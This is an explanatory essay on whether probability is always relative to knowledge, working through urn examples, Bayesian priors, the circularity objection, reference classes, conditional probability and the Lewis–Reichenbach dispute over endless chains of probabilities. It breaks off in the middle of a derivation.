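# Is Probability Always Relative to Knowledge? Priors, the First Datum and the Circularity Objection

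## The question, the vocabulary and the circularity objection

Probability is a measure, from 0 to 1, of how likely a claim is to be true or an event to happen. Mathematicians broadly agree on the rules for calculating with it, but philosophers disagree about what the numbers describe. Many philosophers hold that a claim is probable or improbable only in relation to some body of knowledge, and that its probability may change if that body of knowledge does. This view creates a problem when combined with another common one, that people learn about the world by probable inference from what they observe. If every probability requires knowledge, and knowledge of the world comes from reasoning with probabilities, it is hard to see how anyone's reasoning could have begun.

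### A ball from one of two urns

Two urns look alike from the outside. Urn A holds three black balls and one white ball, and urn B holds one black and three white. An observer has one of the urns, does not know which, and draws a ball without looking inside. The ball is black. How confident should the observer be that this is urn A?

A proposition is anything that is true or false. Let the proposition H be the hypothesis "this is urn A", and let the proposition E be the evidence "the ball is black". Evidence is what a person may take as given when judging other propositions. The observer's credence in H is their degree of belief in it. The prior of H is its probability before E is taken into account, and for now let it be 1/2. The likelihood, written P(E|H), is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true. It is 3/4, since three of the four balls in urn A are black. If the urn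 is urn B, the probability of a black ball is 1/4. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* calls "likelihood" an unfortunate choice of word. The word does invite confusion, because a high likelihood does not by itself make the hypothesis probable.

Multiplying the prior of each urn by the share of each colour in it gives the probabilities of the four possible outcomes:

| | Black ball | White ball |
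|---|---|---|
| Urn A | 3/8 | 1/8 |
| Urn B | 1/8 | 3/8 |

The conditional probability of H given E, written P(H|E), is the part of E's probability that falls to cases where H is also true:

P(H|E) = P(H and E) / P(E) = (3/8) / (3/8 + 1/8) = 3/4

The formula applies whenever P(E) is above zero. Bayes' theorem puts the same quantity in terms of the prior and the likelihood:

P(H|E) = P(E|H) × P(H) / P(E) = (3/4 × 1/2) / (1/2) = 3/4

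The theorem goes back to the clergyman Thomas Bayes. After Bayes died, Richard Price found *An Essay towards solving a Problem in the Doctrine of Chances* among Bayes's papers and sent it to the Royal Society, where it was read in December 1763.

Nobody disputes the theorem, which follows in one line from the definition of conditional probability. But it only relates probabilities that a person holds at one time. Updating them on new evidence requires a further rule, called conditionalization. When a person learns E and nothing more, their new probability of H should equal their old P(H|E). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* breaks the rule into two steps. The observer first sets the probability of every possibility that conflicts with the evidence to zero, which here removes the column for white balls. Then they scale up the remaining probabilities until they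 add to 1, so 3/8 and 1/8 become 3/4 and 1/4. The ratio between these two stays the same because both possibilities include a black ball, so seeing one gives no reason to change it.

The resulting 3/4 is the posterior, the probability of H after the evidence. "Prior" and "posterior" are relative to a particular piece of evidence, so the posterior from one draw is the prior for the next. If the observer puts the ball back, mixes the contents and draws black again, the prior is 3/4 and the new posterior is 9/10.

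### What the 1/2 rested on

The 3/4 depends on the prior as well as on the black ball. If the prior of urn A is p, the posterior after one black ball is 3p/(1 + 2p). An observer who starts at 1/10 ends at 1/4 and still thinks urn B three times as probable as urn A. An observer who starts at 9/10 ends at about 0.96. One who starts at 0 stays at 0 however many black balls are drawn.

So it matters where the 1/2 came from. Kyburg (1993), in *The Scope of Bayesian Reasoning*, uses a similar example with different numbers of balls and stipulates that each urn has an equal chance of being chosen. Given this, even critics of Bayesian statistics have no complaint. Kyburg quotes one of them, the statistician Ronald Fisher: "When there really is exact knowledge a priori Bayes' method is available." But an equal chance is a fact about how the urn was selected. If it was selected by a coin toss, the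 1/2 rests on knowledge about coins, which people have from tossing them, from what others report and from some acquaintance with the physics.

Suppose instead that there was no coin, and the observer finds an urn on a table with no idea how it got there. A prior of 1/2 may still seem the natural choice, because nothing favours either urn, but it now rests on a lack of information. Whether a lack of information can support a number is one of the oldest disputes in the subject. To assign the likelihoods, the observer also had to know what was in the urns and suppose that each ball was as easy to draw as any other. Stating any probability required a list of possibilities, in this case two urns and two colours. Such preconditions are the background of a probability, and not all of them need be evidence.

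The probability axioms fix the value 1 for what must happen and 0 for what cannot, but leave the other starting values open, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) notes. Credences that obey the axioms are coherent, so a prior of 1/10 for urn A is as coherent as one of 1/2.

A prior also includes how a person would learn from evidence. An entry on LessWrong, a discussion site devoted to reasoning, gives the example of a barrel of red and white balls. Someone who thinks that a fixed but unknown tendency determined each ball's colour will take every red ball as a sign that the next is more likely to be red. Someone who is sure that the barrel started with exactly ten of each will think red less likely after drawing one red ball, since its probability falls from 10/20 to 9/19. Both people are coherent and both conditionalize, but they held different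 conditional probabilities before the first draw, and these determined how each would respond to a red ball. For this reason Yudkowsky (2016), in *Prior*, counts a person's "propensity to learn" as part of their prior, along with their state of knowledge. In Yudkowsky's example, a baby has a prior in this sense before it opens its eyes, since there are already facts about which picture of the world it would form from different courses of experience.

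### The objection

In ordinary life the prior for one inference usually comes out of earlier ones. A doctor's prior for a disease reflects past patients, and the observer's prior for the second ball reflected the first. Suppes, in *Where do Bayesian priors come from*, complains that the literature on foundations contains almost no detailed discussion of how past experience does this work. A good account of it would still leave the start of the process unexplained, and the start is what the circularity objection is about:

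1. Every probability is relative to a body of knowledge.
2. Knowledge of the world is gained only by probable inference from data.
3. Probable inference from data needs a probability assigned before the data.

Therefore the first inference needs knowledge that only an earlier inference could supply.

The first datum is the first piece of empirical evidence that Yudkowsky's baby ever receives. To learn anything from it, the baby must already have a probability, by (3). That probability is relative to some body of knowledge, by (1). If this body of knowledge includes any fact about the world, the baby must have inferred that fact from data, by (2), but there were no data before the first datum. Since people plainly do learn from experience, most philosophers would take the argument as a sign that a premise is false or a step is missing, although a sceptic could accept the conclusion.

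Each premise has some support. The economist John Maynard Keynes gave the best-known defence of the first in *A Treatise on Probability* (1921), where he held that calling a proposition probable means nothing unless one specifies the knowledge in question.

The second is appealing because much of what people claim to know goes beyond what they have observed. Eagle (2023), in *Probability and Inductive Logic*, gives the example of ripple marks in a layer of rock far from any coast. Geologists infer that a shallow sea once covered the place, yet the marks do not entail this, and some other process that has since vanished could also have made them. But the word "only" in (2) is strong, because it implies that a person cannot simply see that a ball is black and has to infer it from something else. Keynes thought that people know some things directly, including their own sensations, but admitted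 that it is often unclear when they are knowing a sensation and when they are interpreting it.

The third premise generalises what happened with the urns. According to Huemer's *There Is No Pure Empirical Reasoning* (2017), whenever neither the evidence nor the hypothesis logically settles the other, a low enough prior will leave the hypothesis improbable even given the evidence, and on some coherent assignments of probability the evidence will not support it at all. An inference that justifies its conclusion therefore needs some ground for ruling those assignments out. Huemer does not require people to calculate or to hold any beliefs about probabilities, only to have this justification available.

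The published argument closest to the objection is probably in Huemer's paper. It omits the doubtful "only", since it allows that people know some things by direct observation. Huemer argues against empiricism, which he defines as the view that no claim about the world has any justification independent of experience. One of his examples is a set of experiments that the psychologist Daryl Bem published in 2011. In one experiment, subjects guessed which of two curtains would have a picture behind it, and a computer then chose the position at random. Subjects did significantly better than chance when the pictures were erotic, and eight of Bem's nine experiments gave statistically significant support to precognition. Huemer nevertheless thought, and still thinks, that the results were luck, because the prior probability of seeing the future is so low.

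An empiricist can try to justify that low prior by pointing to the hoaxes and failed replications in the history of psychical research. But inferring from past failures that the next claim is improbable also requires a prior, and justifying that prior from experience requires another. Strictly speaking, this is a regress, but it becomes a circle if someone tries to end it by appealing to a conclusion that already relied on the disputed prior. Huemer ends the regress with probabilities that are justified a priori, that is, independently of experience.

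An older argument, from Bertrand Russell, sounds similar. Russell held that all reasoning from observed cases to unobserved ones presupposes a general principle of induction, which experience cannot establish without circularity. The usual reply is that a rule of inference is not a premise, so a person can reason well by following a good rule without first having any reason to believe in it. Huemer points out that this reply does not answer the argument from priors, because that argument requires probabilities for ordinary propositions, such as "the next ball is black", and not for any principle about reasoning.

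### Ways out, and what a probability might be

Four replies to the objection are open:

- The body of knowledge behind the first probability may be empty of facts, containing only tautologies, which are true by logic alone and carry no information about the world.
- Some knowledge of the world may be direct, so that inference has something to work from that was not itself inferred.
- There need be no first step, if inquirers always find themselves with a stock of opinions already in place and only ever revise it.
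- A first probability need not be known to be right, and a person may simply start with one and let the evidence correct it.

Which of these looks promising depends a good deal on what one takes a probability to be. There are four main accounts. On the logical account, which Keynes held and the philosopher Rudolf Carnap later developed, a probability is the degree to which one proposition supports another, a weaker form of the relation between the premises and the conclusion of a proof. The 1/2 for urn A is then the support that a description of the set-up gives to the proposition that the urn is A. Objective Bayesians take a probability to be the credence that a rational person should have, and hold that the person's evidence largely determines it. For them, 1/2 is the credence that any reasonable observer with the same scanty information should have. On the subjective account, whose classic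 statement is Ramsey's *Truth and Probability*, a probability is the credence that a particular person actually has. In its purest form, the account requires only that credences be coherent and change by conditionalization. The 1/2 is then this observer's opinion, and another observer who begins at 1/10 has made no mistake. Physical accounts make probability a feature of the world, either the frequency of an outcome in a series of trials or a chance, meaning a tendency in the set-up itself. The 1/2 then describes the procedure that selected the urn, and would be the same even if nobody knew anything about that procedure.

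## Whether every probability is relative to evidence

Keynes (1921) defended the first premise of the circularity objection by comparing probability with distance. In *The Meaning of Probability*, the opening chapter of the *Treatise*, he argued that no proposition is probable in itself, just as no place is distant in itself. People who call a place three miles away mean three miles from where they are, or from some other starting point that the listener can supply. Keynes thought "probable" was elliptical in the same way. People who call rain probable mean probable given certain considerations, such as the clouds and the season, which they have in mind but do not mention.

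The comparison also explains how a probability can be relative without being a matter of opinion. Travellers choose their starting point but not its distance from London. Likewise, the facts available differ from person to person, but what those facts make probable is, for Keynes, "independent of our opinion". In Keynes's example, someone who thinks that Darwin gave good grounds for accepting natural selection is claiming that a relation holds between Darwin's evidence and his conclusions, not just reporting an inclination to agree, and they could be wrong. Later evidence does not change this relation. A theory that was probable on the early evidence but became untenable is still probable relative to that evidence, just as a traveller who has arrived is still three miles from where they set out.

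Keynes describes the evidence as a body of knowledge, "actual or hypothetical". An observer who knows that urn A holds three black balls and one white can still ask how probable it would be to draw a black ball if the urn held one black ball and ninety-nine white. The answer is 1/100, although nobody knows or believes that the urn holds that mix. So Keynes's thesis is that every probability is relative to some set of propositions, whether or not anyone knows them to be true.

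### Many probabilities for one proposition

The philosopher C. D. Broad went over the proofs of the early parts of the *Treatise* with Keynes and Russell in 1914, and he largely agreed with the book. In *Critical Notices*, his review of it for the journal *Mind*, Broad (1922) drew two consequences from the thesis. One is that a proposition can be highly probable on given data and still be false, without anyone having misjudged the probability. Even if the urn on the table is in fact urn B, drawing a black ball gives urn A a probability of 3/4. This will happen fairly often, since a quarter of the balls in urn B are black.

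The other consequence is that one proposition has many probabilities at the same time. Suppose all we know about a man is that he has just swallowed arsenic. On these data, he will very probably be dead within half an hour. If we also know that he then took an emetic, his death is much less probable. Broad insists that neither probability is more "correct" than the other, since each is right for its own data.

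Broad also explains why the evidence can never be left out. In deduction, someone who knows p, and knows that p implies q, can assert q by itself. But someone who knows p, and knows that p makes q probable, cannot assert that q is simply probable, because p together with some further fact may make q improbable, as in the case of the emetic.

But if the two probabilities of the man's death are equally correct, it is unclear why a doctor should prefer the one that takes the emetic into account. Keynes answered that an argument has a weight as well as a probability. Relevant new evidence adds to the weight, whether it raises the probability, lowers it or leaves it unchanged. Broad found the question extremely puzzling and wished that Keynes had explained why it is rational to prefer an argument of greater weight. He suggested that every event has some finite set of conditions relative to which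 it is certain to happen or certain not to happen. When the data are scanty, the missing conditions may well be unfavourable. A probability that has stayed high on nearly all the data is a sign that the complete data would make the event certain. This suggestion assumes that complete data would always determine whether an event happens, which may be false for some events.

### Jaynes's notation

If a probability always depends on evidence, a careful writer should show the evidence every time. The physicist E. T. Jaynes made a practice of this. Where most textbooks write Bayes' theorem with a bare P(H), Jaynes (2003), in *Probability Theory*, put a further letter into every term:

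P(H|DX) = P(H|X) × P(D|HX) / P(D|X)

Here D is the data being considered and X is everything else the person knows. Jaynes called X the prior information, although the person need not have learned it before D. In the urn example, X includes the contents of both urns and whatever the observer knows about how one of them came to be on the table.

Stating the background information X explicitly can clear up disputes. Suppose one observer knows that a coin toss selected the urn and gives urn A a prior of 1/2, while another has heard that the person who set the table picks urn B nine times in ten and gives urn A a prior of 1/10. They do not disagree about probability, because they are stating P(H|X) for two different values of X. *Honesty in Inference*, American Scientist's review of Jaynes's book, notes that on this view a probability measures a state of knowledge and may change while the system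 under study stays the same, as it would if the second observer learned about the coin toss.

The notation includes a term, X, for prior information, but this does not show that X must contain anything in particular, such as facts about the world.

### Radioactive decay and chance

Some probabilities do not seem to depend on anyone's information. Radium-226 has a half-life of about 1,600 years, so half of any large collection of its atoms will decay in that time. According to the usual reading of quantum mechanics, a single atom has a probability of 1/2 of decaying within the next 1,600 years, however old it already is, and nothing about the atom settles in advance when it will decay. This looks like a fact about radium. The radium in rocks decayed at the same rate before anyone existed to know about it. Someone who mistakes the atom for uranium-238, whose half-life is about 4.5 billion years,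 will put the probability at roughly one in four million, but the mistake has no effect on the rate at which radium decays.

Keynes's account of chance might cover the radium case. As Broad reports it, an event is a matter of chance when its probability, compared with that of the alternatives, would not change appreciably with any further knowledge of the laws of nature or any practicable increase in knowledge of the facts. The probability of 1/2 for radium fits this account well. It is relative to the evidence that the atom is an undisturbed atom of radium-226, but it is unusually stable, because adding the atom's age or the weather to that evidence would not change it.

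This account is incomplete, because the proposition that an atom is radium-226 does not support any particular half-life by logic alone. Physicists had to measure the half-life, and adding it to the evidence in effect adds the chance of decay. The philosopher David Lewis proposed that a person who is certain that the chance of an event is x, and has no better information, should have a credence of x in that event. This rule treats chance as something that evidence can be about, and so as distinct from the support that the evidence gives.

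Jaynes thought there were no physical chances for evidence to be about. Jaynes (1990) called treating one's own uncertainty as a feature of nature the "Mind Projection Fallacy", and suspected quantum physicists of committing it. Jaynes was in a minority, but the view is not obviously wrong. On David Bohm's interpretation of quantum theory, the exact positions of the particles determine when the atom will decay, and the probability of 1/2 reflects our inability to know those positions. Bohm's interpretation makes the same predictions as the usual one, so the atom is only a possible exception to Keynes's thesis.

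Even if chances are real, they are relative to something, though not to knowledge. Easwaran's *Conditional Probabilities* describes two conceptions of chance. On Lewis's conception, a chance belongs to a world at a time. Easwaran imagines two worlds containing only a series of coin flips, where the chance of tails is always 0.5 in one and always 0.6 in the other. The first six flips could come out the same way in both worlds, and the chances for the seventh would still differ. The chance therefore depends on the world as well as on its complete history up to that point. On the other conception, a chance belongs to an experimental set-up. A coin has a chance of landing heads when flipped fairly, but it may make no sense to ask for its chance of landing heads while it lies in a drawer.

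If chances exist, premise (1) is false as it stands, but this does little to weaken the circularity objection. A chance can guide someone's reasoning only once they have some idea of its value, and people get such ideas by observing things like decaying radium. Even if chances exist, the baby who receives the first datum knows none of their values. The objection needs only the narrower premise that every probability a person can reason with is relative to a body of knowledge.

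### Frequencies and reference classes

Frequencies are also features of the world, and they too are always relative to something other than knowledge, in this case a group. According to a World Health Organization figure that Easwaran quotes, 68% of the people who died in 2012 died of non-communicable diseases such as cancer and diabetes. That frequency is relative to all deaths in 2012, and it would be different among deaths in a single country or age group. If someone asked for the frequency of heart attacks but refused to name any group, we could give them only a count of heart attacks, which is not a probability.

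The group is the reference class. It is hard to assign a probability to a single event because any event belongs to many classes. The nineteenth-century logician John Venn gave an example with invented figures. Nine out of ten English people who go to live in Madeira are harmed by the move, and nine out of ten people with consumption (tuberculosis) benefit from it. John Smith is an Englishman with consumption, so the two classes support opposite conclusions about whether he should go.

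Venn's two figures do not determine the frequency among consumptive English people, the obvious class to consult next. Suppose that 1,000 English people and 1,000 consumptives have moved to Madeira, and that 100 of them are both. Venn's figures allow all 100 to have benefited, if the other 900 English people were all harmed. They also allow all 100 to have been harmed, if the other 900 consumptives all benefited. Even if someone counted the consumptive English, Smith would also belong to narrower classes, such as consumptive Englishmen over fifty and those with a weak heart. Narrowing the class makes it more relevant to Smith but leaves fewer people to count, and a class that matches Smith in every respect contains only Smith.

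The philosopher Alan Hájek has argued that this difficulty, once thought to affect only frequentism, affects most other accounts of probability as well. On the classical account, which counts equally possible cases, a probability depends on how one divides the cases. The logical account gives a different probability for each body of evidence. If a chance is the tendency of a kind of set-up to produce certain results, it depends on the kind, and a single coin toss belongs to many kinds. Subjectivists who require credences to match frequencies or chances have to say which ones. Some accounts escape the difficulty, such as the pure subjectivism that requires only that credences be coherent. Hájek calls these "no-theory" theories because they leave unclear why anyone should use probability as a guide to life.

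Hájek separates two problems. The metaphysical problem is that the probability that Madeira would harm John Smith seems to exist only relative to each class. Hájek thinks this problem disappears once we accept that probability always relates two things, just as a town has a distance only from some other place. The epistemological problem is that Smith still needs to know which of these probabilities to act on when deciding whether to go to Madeira. Hájek concedes that this problem remains. It resembles Broad's question about the emetic, and the advice to use as much evidence as possible helps only when the relevant frequency is available.

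Devanesan (2023), in *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case*, argues that a doctor cannot avoid the problem by treating the probability as a credence about one patient, because the doctor must still decide which objective considerations should bear on that credence. The philosopher Jonathan Fuller had recommended something like this approach for medicine. Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, are more hopeful about predictions for large numbers of people. When two statistical methods disagree about many patients, counting the outcomes in that group can show that at least one method is wrong. Roth and Tolbert accept that statistical tools alone cannot solve the problem for one individual.

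None of this directly supports premise (1). Smith's risk is relative to a class whether or not anyone has surveyed that class, so the reference class problem doesn't show that the risk is relative to knowledge. Knowledge matters when Smith has to choose a class, because Smith can use only frequencies that somebody has observed or has some other reason to accept.

### Which kind of probability comes first

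If probability always relates a claim to evidence, the standard mathematics seems to start with the wrong quantity. Andrei Kolmogorov's 1933 axioms take P(A) as basic, and it has no term for evidence. They then define conditional probability by the formula already used for the urns, P(A and B) / P(B), which has no value when P(B) is zero.

Most textbooks define conditional probability by the ratio formula, P(A|B) = P(A and B)/P(B). Hájek (2003), in *What Conditional Probability Could Not Be*, objects that people were judging how likely one thing is given another long before anyone wrote down the formula, so it is a theory about those judgments and could be wrong. He argues that it is wrong wherever P(B) is zero, vague or undefined while the conditional probability has an obvious value.

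An example with a probability of zero goes back to the mathematician Émile Borel. Suppose that someone picks a point at random on the surface of the Earth, treated as a perfect sphere, so that regions of equal area are equally likely to contain it. Given that the point lies on the equator, the probability that it lies in the western hemisphere is surely 1/2. But the equator is a line and has no area, so the probability that the point lies on it is zero, and the formula requires dividing zero by zero. The point could still lie on the equator, because it has to fall somewhere and every individual place has probability zero.

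A natural repair is to replace the equator with a narrow band around it. Half of the band is in the west, so the ratio stays at 1/2 as the band shrinks. Hájek points out that bands wider in the west than in the east also shrink to the equator, but with a ratio of more than 1/2, so the repair works only if there is some independent reason for choosing the even bands. Kolmogorov knew about the difficulty and devised a more elaborate method that gives the expected 1/2. It in effect conditions on a whole family of alternatives at once, such as all the circles of latitude.

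Hájek puts more weight on cases where the unconditional probabilities do not exist, which Kolmogorov's method does not help with. If you know that a coin is fair but have no idea whether Hájek will toss it, your probability for heads, given that he tosses it fairly, is 1/2. To get this from the formula, you would need a probability that he tosses the coin, and you may have none. Someone might reply that a person can know a ratio without knowing either number, as when an onlooker sees two children balance on a seesaw and can tell that they weigh the same. Hájek answers that the children do have weights, which the onlooker doesn't know, whereas there may be no hidden fact about your credence in the toss. Similarly, a person deciding whether to take a job can judge how probable it is that they would be happy in it, and it would be odd to require them first to work out how probable it is that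 they will accept.

Hájek therefore wants conditional probability to be the basic notion, as it is in systems that Karl Popper and Alfréd Rényi had already worked out. An axiom of Popper's governs how probabilities multiply:

P(A and B|C) = P(A|B and C) × P(B|C)

If C is a tautology, it adds no information, and omitting it leaves P(A and B) = P(A|B) × P(B). When P(B) is above zero, dividing both sides by it gives Kolmogorov's formula, so Popper's system agrees with the formula wherever the formula is defined. When P(B) is zero, both sides are zero whatever P(A|B) is, so the axiom allows P(A|B) to be 1/2 in the equator example.

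Rényi's system goes further, because it allows some propositions to have no probabilities conditional on them. Suppose we want to treat all the positive whole numbers as equally likely. Given that a number is between 1 and 10, the probability that it is 7 is 1/10, and other finite ranges work the same way. But the probability that it is 7 given only that it is a positive whole number has no satisfactory value. If every number had the same positive probability, the total would exceed 1, and if every number had probability zero, the total would be zero instead of 1 on the usual rule for adding infinitely many probabilities. Rényi's system can include all the conditional probabilities for finite ranges and leave out the unconditional one.

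Easwaran agrees that examples like the equator show the limits of the ratio formula, and considers them Hájek's best evidence. Easwaran finds the coin toss less convincing, and thinks that a person who has no credence in a proposition because they have never considered it has no credences conditional on it either. The cases where the condition has probability zero don't prove that conditional probability comes first. On Kolmogorov's more elaborate method, the unconditional probabilities nearly determine the conditional ones, so someone who starts with unconditional probabilities still has a workable theory.

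### Backgrounds and conditions

Hájek has another argument that does not involve zeros or gaps. When someone gives a coin a probability of 1/2 of landing heads, the 1/2 depends on tacit assumptions about the coin, the toss and the immediate surroundings. Hájek takes the probability to be conditional on these assumptions and on the rest of the person's evidence, though it may seem unconditional. He quotes Bruno de Finetti, a founder of the subjective account, who held that every evaluation of probability is conditional on the person's "mentality or psychology" and especially on their state of information.

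Easwaran replies that de Finetti conflates a person's information with their mentality. Information consists of propositions, such as "the coin is balanced", which can have probabilities and so can stand to the right of the bar in P(A|B). Mentality, which is not a proposition, belongs to the background that has to be in place before there is a probability at all.

The difference matters if two reasonable people can have the same information and different credences. Suppose two observers know only what is in the two urns, and one gives urn A a prior of 1/2 while the other gives it 1/10. Conditionalizing a single probability function on their shared information cannot give both numbers. Easwaran would therefore write each observer's credences as a separate function, labelled with the person and the time. Each function already reflects what the observer knows, since it gives probability 1 to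 every known proposition. Conditionalizing it again on that knowledge changes nothing, so in this case the conditional probability is no more fundamental than the unconditional one.

If the evidence permits only one rational credence, there is a single probability function, and each person's rational credence is that function conditional on what they know. The philosopher Isaac Levi worked out an intermediate view, on which people may reasonably differ in their standing commitments about how to respond to evidence. A person's credences are then conditional on their knowledge, with their commitment as part of the background.

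One test of whether something is a condition is whether the probability can be reversed. Bayes' theorem can convert the probability of a black ball given urn A into the probability of urn A given a black ball. The philosopher Paul Humphreys noticed that this fails for some chances. When an experimenter freely chooses to set up an experiment, the outcome has a chance given the set-up. Reversing this would require a chance of the set-up given the outcome, but a free choice may not have a chance. Easwaran concludes that the set-up is background rather than a condition.

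The same goes for hypotheses in frequentist statistics. Suppose an urn holds seven black balls and three white. The probability that the second ball drawn is black is 7/10, or 7/9 if the first was white and was not put back. Both numbers depend on the hypothesis about what the urn holds. A frequentist gives that hypothesis no probability because it is not the outcome of a repeatable experiment. The frequentist should therefore treat it as background to both numbers. The colour of the first ball does have a probability, so it counts as a condition. Some statisticians mark the distinction by writing P(E; H) instead of P(E|H) when H is a hypothesis.

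Easwaran sorts the different kinds of probability like this:

| Kind of probability | What it depends on | Is this a condition? |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency in an actual class | The reference class | Yes |
| Logical or evidential probability | The evidence | Yes, but the evidence may be empty |
| Credence, if evidence permits only one | The evidence | Yes, but the evidence may be empty |
| Credence, if reasonable people may differ | The person and the time | No |
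| Chance | The world and the time, or the set-up | No |
| Frequency in imagined repetitions | The hypothesis and the set-up | No |

"Evidential probability", in Timothy Williamson's sense, is probability relative to everything that a person knows. According to Easwaran, frequency in an actual class is the only kind of probability that is clearly always conditional on something substantial. This is awkward for the circularity objection, because such frequencies do not depend on knowledge, and the evidence may be empty for the kinds of probability that do.

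### Conditioning on a tautology

Let T be a tautology, such as "everything is identical to itself". Since T cannot be false, its probability is 1, and the proposition "H and T" is true in exactly the same cases as H. So:

P(H|T) = P(H and T) / P(T) = P(H) / 1 = P(H)

Hájek uses this identity to argue that unconditional probabilities are a special case of conditional ones. Easwaran notes that it equally supports the opposite view, since a probability conditional only on a tautology is effectively unconditional. Similarly, in deductive logic, describing a theorem as something that follows from a tautology is equivalent to describing it as something that follows from no premises. If a logical probability is a weaker form of entailment, then P(H|T), where T is a tautology, is the degree to which H comes close to being a theorem.

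The identity exposes an ambiguity in premise (1) of the circularity objection. "Every probability is relative to a body of knowledge" may mean that there is always some proposition to the right of the bar. Keynes's comparison with distance and Popper's system both support this claim. But the proposition could be T, which contains no information about urns, balls or anything else that the baby would have to learn from experience. A circle arises only if every probability is relative to some empirical knowledge, which is a stronger claim. The weaker claim does not imply the stronger one, and the arsenic and Madeira examples give no reason to believe the stronger one, since they show only that probabilities vary with the empirical evidence.

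A defender of premise (1) could answer that writing "P(H|T)" does not guarantee that it has a value. The question "How far is London from nowhere in particular?" is grammatical but has no answer. On Keynes's view, many probabilities have no numerical value, and two of them may not even be comparable as greater or less, so it is not eccentric to deny that a tautology supports "this is urn A" to any definite degree. Rényi's example of the whole numbers shows that a consistent system can do without such values.

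This answer has a drawback, however. In Rényi's system, 7 has a probability of 1/10 given that the number is between 1 and 10, even though it has no unconditional probability. Statisticians use this in practice. They sometimes begin with an "improper prior", which spreads equal weight over an infinite range and so cannot add up to 1, and still get an ordinary posterior once they have data. If the baby's first datum can support a hypothesis in this way, the baby does not need a value for P(H|T) to learn. A defender could fairly reply that somebody still has to choose the weights before the data arrive, and that this choice needs a justification as much as a prior does. But that reply relies on premise (3) and no longer uses premise (1).

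The defender might instead appeal to the experience needed to understand a proposition. Nobody can assign a probability to "this is urn A" without the concept of an urn, and people get such concepts from experience. Keynes (1921) lends this some support in *Probability in Relation to the Theory of Knowledge*, the second chapter of the *Treatise*. He says a person has to be acquainted with the sensation of yellow and with the meanings of certain words before they can know a proposition such as "yellow is a colour". But Keynes also held that acquaintance is not yet knowledge. Someone may need to have seen colours to understand what "the next ball is black" means, and still have no evidence about whether it is true. To restore the circularity, the defender would have to show that understanding a proposition always involves knowing some fact about the world, and that people could only have inferred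 this fact.

The same chapter contains what is probably the best defence of premise (1), because it explains why knowledge is relevant. Keynes distinguishes a "primary" proposition, such as "this is urn A", from a "secondary" proposition, which asserts that given evidence makes the primary one probable to a certain degree. The relation between evidence and conclusion holds whether or not anyone notices it. But for a person's credence of 3/4 in urn A to be rational, they must know both the evidence and the secondary proposition that this evidence supports urn A to degree 3/4. Keynes therefore thought that rational belief of any degree can arise only from knowledge. This remains true when the evidence is a tautology, since the person must still know how strongly the tautology supports the hypothesis.

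So premise (1) can still hold in the case of T, provided that "knowledge" includes knowledge of logical relations. But premise (2) concerns only knowledge of the world. If people can know a secondary proposition directly, by reflecting on the propositions involved, then the first probability rests on knowledge that required no earlier inference, and the objection fails. Keynes believed that people can do this, but admitted that some are better at it than others and that some relations of probability may be impossible for anyone to know. Ramsey denied that he could perceive any such relations, so a defender of the objection could argue that nobody has this knowledge.

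## Whether probable beliefs must rest on something certain

Premise (2) of the circularity objection is that people gain knowledge of the world only by probable inference from data. In *Mind and the World-Order* (1929), the American philosopher Clarence Irving Lewis (not the David Lewis who linked credence to chance) accepted that our knowledge of nature is only ever probable, but argued that probabilities must rest in the end on something certain. If Lewis was right, premise (2) is false, because anyone with probable beliefs would also need some certain ones, which could not have come from probable inference.

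Hans Reichenbach, a German philosopher of science and a leading frequentist, read the book soon after it came out and wrote to Lewis in July 1930 to disagree. They argued about it on and off until 1952. In *Fading Foundations*, Atkinson and Peijnenburg (2017) reconstruct the dispute from the two men's letters and papers and supply the proof that Reichenbach never gave.

Like Keynes, Lewis and Reichenbach both thought that a probability statement without a condition is shorthand for one with a condition. For Reichenbach, in *Philosophical Foundations of Probability*, the condition was a reference class rather than a body of knowledge. The two disagreed about what happens when the condition is itself only probable and so needs a further condition.

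### Lewis's argument and the missing term

Lewis thought that the probabilities along such a chain multiply. Suppose a ground gives a proposition a probability of 3/4, but the ground itself has a probability of only 3/4. On Lewis's view, the proposition's probability is then 9/16. If the ground rests on another that is also only 3/4 probable, the result is multiplied by 3/4 again, and after ten such factors it is about 0.06. A chain that never reached anything certain would reduce every probability to zero. But some things plainly are probable, so Lewis concluded that the chain must end in a certainty. In 1946 he still held that "if anything is to be probable, then something must be certain."

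The two urns show what is wrong with the multiplication. Multiplying the 1/2 for urn A by the 3/4 for a black ball from it gives 3/8, which is only the probability that the urn is A *and* the ball is black. Urn B contains a black ball too and adds another 1/8. To find the probability of a proposition X from an uncertain ground G, we have to include the case where G is false:

P(X) = P(X|G) × P(G) + P(X|not G) × P(not G)

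This is the rule of total probability. Lewis left out the second term.

The rule of total probability makes P(X) a weighted average of P(X|G) and P(X|not G), so P(X) can't be lower than the smaller of the two. Atkinson and Peijnenburg (2005) point out in *Probability without certainty* that P(X) must therefore be above zero if both conditional probabilities are. The first link of a chain is then enough to keep the probability from falling to zero, whatever the probabilities further back.

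Bertrand Russell made the same mistake independently in *Human Knowledge* (1948). Russell's chain was slightly different, since each link gave the probability that the previous statement of probability was correct, but he too multiplied the factors together and expected to get zero. Reichenbach pointed out the missing term in a letter of March 1949, and Russell replied on 22 April that Reichenbach was right about "the mathematical error". (Even an endless product of fractions need not be zero. The product 3/4 × 8/9 × 15/16 × ..., in which each factor is 1 minus the next square fraction, approaches 1/2. The philosopher W. V. Quine had made this point about infinite products in lectures in 1946, without noticing that multiplication was the wrong operation in the first place.)

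Lewis was harder to persuade. In December 1951, he, Reichenbach and the philosopher Nelson Goodman spoke at a symposium on "the given" at Bryn Mawr. Reichenbach called the demand for certainty "a remnant of rationalism". Lewis answered that Reichenbach was trying to make probabilities stand up by leaning them against one another, and that "unless some of them can stand up alone, they will all fall flat". Lewis also doubted that the correction made any difference, and challenged Reichenbach to prove that an endless chain of probabilities can settle on a definite value other than zero. Reichenbach died in April 1953 without answering.

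### The value of an endless chain

Atkinson and Peijnenburg took up the challenge. Let G0 be the proposition in question, G1 its ground, G2 the ground of G1, and so on without end. Suppose that at every link, a proposition has probability a if its ground is true and b if its ground is false, where a is greater than b, so that the ground does support it. By the rule of total probability:

P(G0) = a × P(G1) + b × (1 − P(G1)) = b + (a − b) × P(G1)

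We don't know P(G1), but the same rule applies to it, so P(G1) = b + (a − b) × P(G2). Putting this into the first equation gives:

P(G0) = b + b(a − b) + (a − b)² × P(G2)

Repeating the substitution until we reach Gn gives:

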